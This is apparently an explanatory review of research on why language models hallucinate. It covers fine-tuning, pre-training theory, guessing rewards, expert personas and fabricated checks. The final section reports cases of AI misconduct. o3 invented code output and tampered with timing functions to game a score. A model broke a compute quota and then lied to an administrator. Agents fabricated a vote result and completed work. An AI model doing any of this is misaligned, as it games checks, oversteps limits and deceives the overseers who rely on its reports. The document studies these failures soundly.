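If half of the training examples were unknown facts and the model learned all of them, the last term would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The damage was greatest when the training data contained only unknown facts. In that case, between the early stopping point and the end of training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts the model had originally known best.

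The model learned the new facts, as Goldberg's reader had expected, but became less reliable about others. Its accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where one place is located could make it worse at answering who founded something else. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

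They also tried relabeling the unknown facts as "I don't know" in a training set where these made up half of the examples. With early stopping, the model trained on the relabeled set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary model answered every question and got 43% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model apparently responded "I don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly.

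### A replication that points to interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in accuracy with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts in that data. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

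The researchers then tested whether a habit of guessing was the cause. They reasoned that if it were, learning unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the facts were about. They taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were random labels. With ten thousand facts, sets of names did more damage the more closely they resembled real cities in the model's internal representations.

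Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so training it to place "Bergadena" in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes supporting evidence from Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

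The experiment does not entirely rule out a learned habit of guessing. A model can easily tell a random label from a city's name, so it might learn to guess about the labels but not about real cities. The study also counted only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument was mainly about questions the model can't answer, which Kang and colleagues had tested more directly. The losses that Gekhman and colleagues measured now look more like forgetting than imitation, but the evidence about unfamiliar questions remains valid.

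### How much changes when the unknown claims are gone

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to measuring how much imitation contributes in ordinary training. They took general requests with answers written by people and split each answer into separate claims. They then asked the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, several differently worded questions about each claim to test whether it could recall the fact consistently. It failed this test on about a fifth of the claims that depended on factual knowledge.

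The researchers fine-tuned the model on three versions of these answers, which had the same requests and the same number of refusals and were meant to differ only in the proportion of known claims. They then had each model describe 500 varied subjects and write 500 biographies, and checked its claims against outside sources.

| Known claims in training answers | Unsupported claims about varied subjects | Unsupported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
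|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.3% | 48.2% | 214 |
| 50% | 21.3% | 60.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 21.0% | 60.9% | 4 |

Training only on known claims reduced the proportion of unsupported claims by a little over a quarter for varied subjects and by about a fifth for biographies. This supports Schulman, although training only on unknown claims did no worse than training on an even mixture, and he might have expected it to. The percentages leave out refused requests. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the biographies, so some of its improvement probably came from avoiding obscure people rather than describing them more accurately.

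The model still made many errors after the researchers removed the unknown claims from the data, and nearly half of what it wrote in biographies was wrong. Their test for known claims is imperfect, so some unknown ones may have remained. Still, most of this small model's unsupported claims seem to have had another source.

### Errors that begin in pre-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model picks up errors before anyone fine-tunes it, even if every statement in its pre-training text is true. Their proof connects writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A model can do the simpler task if it accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it classifies badly in this way, it must also write falsehoods:

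error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The classification test draws half of its examples from V and half from E, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces the statements it accepts with how often they occur in the training text.

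With a birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cutoff is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cutoff, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which agrees with the 364 in 365 chance that the model names the wrong day.

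The theory also links errors to rarity for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it.

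A model could escape the bound by always writing "I don't know", but it would predict the training text poorly and δ would be large. The result applies to *base models*, which have had only pre-training. Kalai and colleagues describe the work as entirely theoretical and see no reason in principle why later training could not remove hallucinations.

Their account overlaps with imitation, because pre-training is itself a form of behavior cloning. Someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth or looks it up, but a model trained on obituaries learns to state a date with the same confidence and has no way to find the right one. The same theory covers the researcher checking proofs, who has only two possible verdicts. Leaving aside her rare mistakes, a model that can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones must get at least 30% of its verdicts wrong. An imitator that gives each verdict as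 often as she does gets 41.4% wrong.

The theory also covers errors that have little to do with what an author knew. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed. They attribute such mistakes to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably.

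### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that hallucinations persist through later training because developers are trying to do well on tests that reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

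Benchmark scores affect a model only if developers consider them when training it or choosing between versions of it. The effect of training rewards is easier to test. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining to answer also scored −3, the models increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. They increasingly declined when declining scored 0. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0, so in both cases the models had learned the response with the higher average score.

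This helps explain why Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to reduce invention while later researchers have reported the opposite. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, cites two earlier studies in stating that the usual method of rewarding correct outcomes tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related result in which training on mathematics made models more likely to invent the use of tools. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers, often without a severe loss of performance.

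The public model OLMo 3 offers a rare view of the training process because its developers released versions from successive stages. Becker and colleagues found that 69.3% of its claims in biographies were unsupported after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 54.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 48.2% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, refusals rose from 9 to 229 out of 500. On varied subjects, the proportion of unsupported claims hardly changed. In this case, later training reduced errors mainly where the model also learned to refuse.

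In commercial models, too, willingness to guess can vary separately from knowledge. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. The hallucination rates can't be proportions of all questions, since GPT-5's two figures add up to more than 100%. The results are too old to describe current models, but they show that a model could hallucinate less than others that knew more.

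### Errors about facts the model knows

These explanations all concern models that lack an answer and give one anyway. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied models that seem to have the necessary facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one detail, which ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. For example, a description might mention major contributions to physics but add that the person did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. They also asked a separate question about that detail for each scientist.

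They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each with less and more reasoning and without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, so recent models had no single hallucination rate even on one test. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on items where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% came on items where it had answered both wrongly. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%.

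Hu and colleagues propose that a common association from the pre-training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, overrides the detail that should decide the answer, but they could not inspect that text to confirm this. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, which suggests that many of its errors came from failing to use knowledge it had.

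Missing knowledge still mattered. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 6.3% of the items for which it had answered both separate questions correctly, and on 37.2% of the rest. Hu and colleagues designed their questions to provoke this kind of failure, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They did not study open-ended invention, where Schulman's argument applies most directly.

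### The share that belongs to imitation

The explanations make some different predictions, so it is possible to tell them apart to some extent:

| Observation | Fine-tuning on answers the model did not know | Fitting the pre-training text | Rewards for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models invent answers about obscure facts | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Base models make errors before fine-tuning | Not predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
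| Relabeling unfamiliar training examples changes replies to unfamiliar questions | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Changing the reward for declining changes how often a model guesses | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Models fail to use facts they can state | Not predicted | Partly predicted | Not predicted |

We can therefore learn little from an invented date or book title about why the model invented it. Experiments that change one stage of training and keep the rest the same provide better evidence.

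If imitation means only fine-tuning on people's answers, it is probably a minor cause. The best available estimate is the reduction Becker and colleagues found, between a fifth and just over a quarter, though it comes from one small model and partly reflects refusals. If imitation also includes pre-training, its share is much larger. A model that invents an obscure fact is usually producing the kind of statement an informed author would have made, and the statistical theory explains why that statement will often be wrong. Even this broader kind of imitation does not explain miscounted letters or facts that a model knows but fails to use.

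Rewards then affect how often users see the guesses. Rewarding a model more for declining than for guessing may stop it from making guesses it learned to make by imitation. If declining brings no reward, a model may guess even when it could have declined. The share of hallucination that comes from imitation could therefore differ considerably between today's commercial assistants. Outsiders have little chance of measuring it, because they would need the training data and intermediate versions of the models, which companies seldom release.

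## Does speaking as an expert make a model more accurate, or only more assured?

In 2023 several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning small public models on its answers. Some claimed near parity, and the makers of Vicuna put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this copying transferred knowledge or only style. They fine-tuned models of several sizes on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal or better.

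The researchers also gave the models Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Fine-tuning data | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations lowered the scores. Part of that drop may come from the form of the answers, since the test requires an exact match and this training encourages longer replies. But the same models also failed to improve on tests of general knowledge and programming.

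The imitation models' tone changed far more. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 99% after the smallest of three amounts of training and 98% for ChatGPT. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on an older one. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

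Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation models learn style rather than content, except that copying did raise scores when the training examples resembled the test. Later work has added another exception. The 2023 models mostly copied finished answers, but developers now often train a student model on a teacher model's written-out reasoning, which the student can learn to carry out itself. Ruan and colleagues improved a small model's mathematics this way, using reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. Kim and colleagues found that copied solutions can also do harm when the model writing them has already seen the answer.

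What a student model learns depends on the text it copies. Gudibande's models became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT, whose answers included refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the harmful requests in their tests. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which had plenty of mathematics and code but no examples of refusing.

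### Talking like a specialist and doing the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish interactional expertise from contributory expertise. *Interactional expertise*, the subject of their 2015 paper *Expertise Revisited I*, is the ability to speak the language of a discipline without being able to practice it, as Plaisance and Kennedy summarize it in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work. Someone who had spent years among physicists might discuss their experiments sensibly but be unable to run one.

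According to a review in American Scientist, Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise could give people adequate knowledge when they lack the time or capacity to become practitioners. The reviewer found this promising but objected that it leaves a juror or a patient without guidance on how to decide.

The 2023 imitation models had less than interactional expertise. Someone with that expertise speaks a discipline's language and ought to be able to satisfy the people who practice it. The models impressed crowd workers, but a specialist would have seen at once that the answer about machine-learning methods was wrong. Language models are therefore poorly described as lacking only contributory expertise.

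Other models have more contributory expertise, meaning they can do some of the expert's work themselves. A model that imitates a researcher and can follow half of the proofs it receives is doing the researcher's work on those proofs. A human reviewer who can't follow a proof will usually struggle to discuss it, but the model's reviews read the same whether it followed the proof or guessed.

People also acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists, who tell them things that never reach print. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne) compares how scientists build knowledge with how models gather data. One example is a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they ignored a "fringe science" paper about gravitational waves. If scientists share such reasons mainly in conversation, a model's training data may include the paper but not the reasons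 for ignoring it. A sociologist who had heard the reasons could write, "The physicists I know don't take this seriously," while a model trained on physicists' own writing is more likely to give the verdict as though it were a physicist.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Users often begin a request with a *persona prompt*, such as "You are a leading physicist". This could improve the answer, because the pre-training text comes from both amateurs and professionals, and the prompt might lead the model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. Or the prompt could change only how the answer sounds.

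The proof-checking case shows how to tell these effects apart. Suppose an imitator can do the researcher's check on half of the proofs, but without a persona it writes like a casual forum poster and guesses on all of them. A persona that got it to use its ability would cut the share of flawed proofs it passes from 71.5% to about 38%, while a persona that changed only its tone would leave that share at 71.5%.

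On questions with known answers, expert personas have mostly had little effect on accuracy or slightly reduced it. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) tested seven medical roles with six models and three sets of medical questions, and none of the roles changed accuracy significantly. The models did about as well as a "medical student" as they did as an "expert doctor", so the label did not change the models' knowledge or how much of it they used.

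*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results for nine public models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Llama-3.1-70B improved most often, on 37% of tasks, when the persona named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. But when the persona named a very narrow specialty, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on only half as many.

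Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one of their examples, a small model had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a mathematics expert persona it began adding up the wrong outcomes.

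The length of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a single sentence, "You are an expert in [field]," while the longest personas in the other study were detailed descriptions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason suggest that a persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

### When longer answers look more expert

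Personas look more useful for open-ended answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model score the answers out of five. A simple expert persona raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More detailed personas, matched to each question, raised depth and lowered clarity further, and the answers were considerably longer. On average, personas did best when users wanted advice, and plain prompts did best when users wanted a concept explained.

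*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to requests from real conversations, with and without the role the user had assigned. The table gives the changes for four of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale. A plus means the persona improved the score.

| Model | Domain correctness | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following explicit instructions |
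|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

Every model followed explicit instructions less reliably when given a persona. A program could check these instructions, which included word limits and required closing phrases. Ji and colleagues say that personas increase unsupported specifics, which are details such as citations or statistics that an answer asserts without a basis. They give the example of a "cardiologist" whose guideline included an invented reference. But the average change was small for all eight models, and for two of them the number of unsupported specifics fell slightly.

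The gains in correctness are the best evidence here that a persona can bring out knowledge, but they are hard to trust fully because the judge was a language model that looked nothing up. Such a judge may rate an answer full of specialist terms as more correct than it is. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 rated the imitation models' answers highly for much the same reasons as the crowd workers did.

Human specialists also find this question hard to settle. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare answers that medical models had given with and without medical personas. The clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning.

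In a more objective part of the same study, five medical models decided whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised its accuracy by about 20 points on 1,466 emergency cases, mostly people who might have had a stroke. The same personas often lowered accuracy by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. A persona could produce both results by making a model more likely to recommend emergency care, without adding any medical knowledge. If that is what happened, these personas would be useful in an emergency department but would make decisions worse in a family doctor's office.

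### Does the persona earn its confidence?

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured both the accuracy and the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on science questions from high school to doctoral level. The questions came in sets of ten. Each model answered as an expert in the subject, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, it estimated how many of the ten it would get right.

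The models predicted that they would answer more accurately as experts than as laymen, but their accuracy was about the same in every role. They imitated the difference in confidence between experts and laymen without the difference in knowledge that would justify it. This is the most direct evidence on whether an expert persona makes a model more confident without making it more accurate, though the models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently.

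The medical personas also improved calibration on the emergency medicine cases, but Abdullahi and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models gave to the three possible decisions. A patient reading the advice would see only the wording, which can sound equally sure whatever those probabilities are.

Even when accuracy rises, the expertise named in the prompt may not be the cause. In tests by Hu, Rostami and Thomason, the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, even one unrelated to the subject. The researchers attribute this to the longer prompt, which they think activates the kind of reasoning these models learned in training. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, could also lower accuracy, by almost 30 points in the worst case. They looked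 for the worst result among several names and colors, which makes drops easier to find, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce one that large.

A developer who wants to know whether "You are a leading mathematician" makes a proof-checking model more accurate should compare it with no persona and with an irrelevant persona of the same length. If the two personas raise accuracy equally, the model has benefited from a longer prompt. If only the mathematician persona raises it, that persona has probably brought out some ability the model already had.

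### Imitating a particular person

Imitating a named researcher seems more useful than imitating a generic expert, because the model could reproduce her own judgments. The generated tweets that passed for real ones by members of Congress showed that a model can capture a person's manner. Testing whether it also captures the researcher's views requires asking both her and the model new questions and comparing their answers.

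Agreement can be a misleading measure, though. An imitator that cannot check proofs, and copies only how often the researcher approves them, will agree with her verdict on about 59% of proofs:

0.715 × 0.715 + 0.285 × 0.285 ≈ 0.592

A program that approved everything would agree with her 71.5% of the time. The imitator that can do her check on half of the proofs would agree with her on about 80%, but it would still pass about 38% of the flawed ones. Most of the agreement comes from sound proofs, where approving is enough to match her verdict.

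People aren't perfectly consistent either. If the researcher reviewed the same manuscripts a month later and changed a tenth of her verdicts, we couldn't expect an imitator to match her first verdicts much more than 90% of the time. A fair test would compare how often the imitator matches her first verdicts with how often she matches them herself, and report the results for flawed proofs separately.

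### Borrowed names and false credentials

Grammarly's "expert review" feature put real names on such imitations without this kind of test. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* says that the company launched the feature in August 2025, and that a user who pasted in a draft news article would see a series of pop-ups with suggestions. Grammarly used the names of people including the journalist Kara Swisher and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. A living expert could have disowned bad advice only if she knew about it. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reports that Julia Angwin didn't know Grammarly was using her name until she learned it from another journalist's reporting.

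According to Times Higher Education, her complaint is that the company violated her privacy and stopped her from controlling the commercial use of her name. That claim does not depend on the quality of the advice, because even good suggestions would have carried her name without her consent.

Other chatbots have claimed qualifications instead of using someone else's name. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character that already had about 45,500 interactions with users.

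The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator described feeling sad and empty, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment, according to Michigan Public's (2026) report on the lawsuit. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it allegedly replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also allegedly claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave a false Pennsylvania license number.

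If the allegations are true, the chatbot, Emilie, behaved as we would expect a close imitator to behave. Psychiatrists normally say they are licensed when a patient asks, so a model predicting a psychiatrist's reply will tend to say the same. The license matters to the patient because it shows that someone has examined the doctor's competence, and no one had examined Emilie's.

Pennsylvania's case against the company rests on its chatbots' claim to be licensed. The state accuses them of "the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports. Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* calls this strategy novel because earlier suits against such companies alleged wrongs such as defamation or wrongful death. It also reports that 42 state attorneys general sent a joint letter the previous December to Character.AI and twelve other firms, including OpenAI,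 Google, Meta and Anthropic, warning that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal.

According to the law firm Dechert, a New York bill, S7263A, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability under its provisions by telling users that they are not talking to a person. Penalties would be up to $15,000 a day. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the bill, because an amendment removed the right of individuals to sue. The state Senate passed it on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly.

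## Why do models report checks they never made?

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published a study of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release. During the tests o3 had no tool for running code, but it told users it had run code to get its answers, and 71 times it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside the chat. These were *fabricated checks*, meaning reports of a test, calculation or reading that the model did not carry out.

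In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number and then questioned the answer. o3 said it had tested the number with a Python program and gave what looked like the program's output, including timings. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake and claimed it had found a real prime but lost it when it closed the program.

A hallucinated birthday gives a user a false fact. o3's invented output also gave the user a false reason to stop looking for errors.

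Transluce used automated investigators to test how readily models did this. These investigators are language models that converse with another model and try to draw out a particular behavior. They held 400 conversations with each model using instructions alone, then another 500 with each model, and 2,000 with o3, after also seeing sample conversations. A separate model graded the transcripts. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, made such false claims more often than the GPT models in the study.

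Transluce warned against reading these rates as general comparisons between models. The investigators were looking for fabricated checks, so their conversations were unlike ordinary use. The study is good evidence that o3 repeatedly fabricated checks, but weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have encountered one.

### How o3 might have learned to do this

Imitation is an obvious possible cause, since programmers' posts are full of sentences such as "I ran this and it works". The mention of the laptop is strong evidence for imitation, because it is a detail from human life that would not make an answer more correct.

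But the GPT models had also learned from programmers' posts. If imitation were the only cause, they should have fabricated checks about as often as the o-series models. The comparison suggests that something else made fabrication more common in the o-series, though given Transluce's warning, it isn't precise enough to be conclusive.

Reinforcement learning could be why models report checks they never made. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on how the company tested the two models, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on their written reasoning. If developers reward only the final answer, a correct answer with an invented test gets the same reward as one with an honest account. Suppose a model that cannot follow proofs has learned to approve all of them, and 70% of the proofs are correct. With one point for each correct verdict, it averages 0.70 whether it adds "I read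 every line" or "I haven't read it", so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the false claim.

Training can also teach a model to fake evidence of success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. When asked to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. A model that was rewarded for false measurements during training might also learn to report tests it never ran, though METR's result does not show that o3 learned to do so this way.

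According to the card, o3 also makes more claims overall than its predecessor, o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 got 59% right and had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. Fabricated checks may have been part of the same tendency to make more claims.

Another possibility is that o3 kept a habit from working with tools. It normally runs Python or searches the web as part of its reasoning. Without those tools, it may have continued to announce results as though it had just run the code. This would be an unusual case of an AI imitating an expert, because the better-informed expert would be the same model with its tools switched on.

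Human raters could make things worse, because they see what a model writes but not what it did. Suppose that raters value signs of care and give an extra 0.05 points to any review that mentions a line-by-line reading. The imitator now earns 0.75 for the false claim and 0.70 for the honest one, so training pushes it towards lying about the reading. Developers could audit a share *q* of the reviews and subtract a penalty *c* for each false claim they find. With *b* for the raters' bonus, the false claim stops paying when

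q × c > b

If the penalty is one point, they must audit more than 5% of the reviews. The auditors also need a way to tell whether the model did the reading. But developers also trained the GPT models on human ratings, so this pressure alone would not explain why the o-series did worse.

The o-series models also lose their own reasoning between turns. Unlike the GPT models, they write out long reasoning before each answer, and the system deletes it from the conversation before the next turn. When a user asks how o3 found its prime number, the conversation contains the number but not the reasoning that led to it. The accurate reply would be "I have no record of how I got that", but people seldom need to write this about something they have just done, so the training text contains few examples for the model to copy.

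Deleted reasoning is a better explanation for why o3 defended its claims than for why it made them, since a model still has its reasoning when it writes its first answer. The explanation also fits poorly with a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave the model a goal, strongly nudged it to pursue that goal, and set a quota of 100 computing credits that it was told not to change. The model raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator asked about this, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success. Changing the quota was an action, not just a thought, so deleted reasoning is a less natural explanation for the false reply.

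The most plausible explanation is that models learned to make these claims from human text, later training failed to remove them, and losing access to their earlier reasoning makes the claims harder for models to retract. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because the o-series and GPT models differed in several ways at once. Developers could learn more by changing one part of the training, or by leaving the earlier reasoning in the conversation, and counting the false reports again.

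### Agents that could have checked

o3 could not have run the code it described. Many newer systems work as *agents*, which can run programs, browse the web and send messages, so they often could do the checks they report. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes false reports in the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals.

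Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had programmed a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. Another time it claimed to have sent emails and set up web pages for its online store, until a follower of the project wrote to say that none of this had happened. o3 made up the result of a public vote on whether it should stay on as the group's leader and claimed it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the actual votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

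The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. This doesn't rule out deception, since an agent can deceive without writing down a plan. But in some cases the transcripts suggest another explanation.

In one case, Claude agents were promoting a web tool for finding out who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International politely declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the reply as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's own notes recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation. One email also said that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded. The test was real, but o3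 had run it, and crediting it to Heifer would make it carry more weight.

The agents were treating earlier text as evidence, much as the proof-checking imitator does with its own verdict. o3 also tended to invent placeholder data when it got stuck, such as a name and password for a Twitter account. Tekofsky suspected that the note that the data was fake would be lost when o3's memory was later condensed. In tests with the other agents, o3 was unusually prone to this. These are striking examples rather than a random sample, and the models have since been replaced by their developers.

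Similar problems appear in accounts of newer models. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings from 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5 for everyday work. The six recurring kinds of failure included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists failures from Anthropic's report on that model. The model had claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it was not, and it had fabricated a verification. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither reports how often these failures occurred.

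In these cases the missing information was within the model's reach, so greater ability alone would not have prevented the false reports.

### Measured rates in 2026

The clearest recent measurements come from tests in which the model lacks a tool it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with tasks that would normally require a web search, but with the search tool unavailable. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to mention this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. The table shows the share of responses that failed each test.

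| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention that search is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Hallucinates when a needed tool is missing | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |

The two rows measure different things, so they do not show that one company's models are more honest than the other's. A model can fail OpenAI's test by leaving something out, without claiming to have searched. Anthropic's test is closer to the o3 case. Earlier Claude models often wrote a command and its supposed result as if a program had run, whereas Mythos Preview tended to state that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative. Progress was not steady, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed 64.9% of the time, less often than its successor, Opus 4.6.

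The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the details of a test. In the first version of the search test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the slightly updated version used for the table, it failed nearly fifty times as often. When OpenAI gave Astra a time budget instead of its maximum reasoning setting, Astra's failure rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%, even with a simulated budget of one year.

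OpenAI also tested for false statements at the end of coding tasks, including false claims about what the model had done or checked, which tools it could access, and whether it was still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and removed the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting what users will see.

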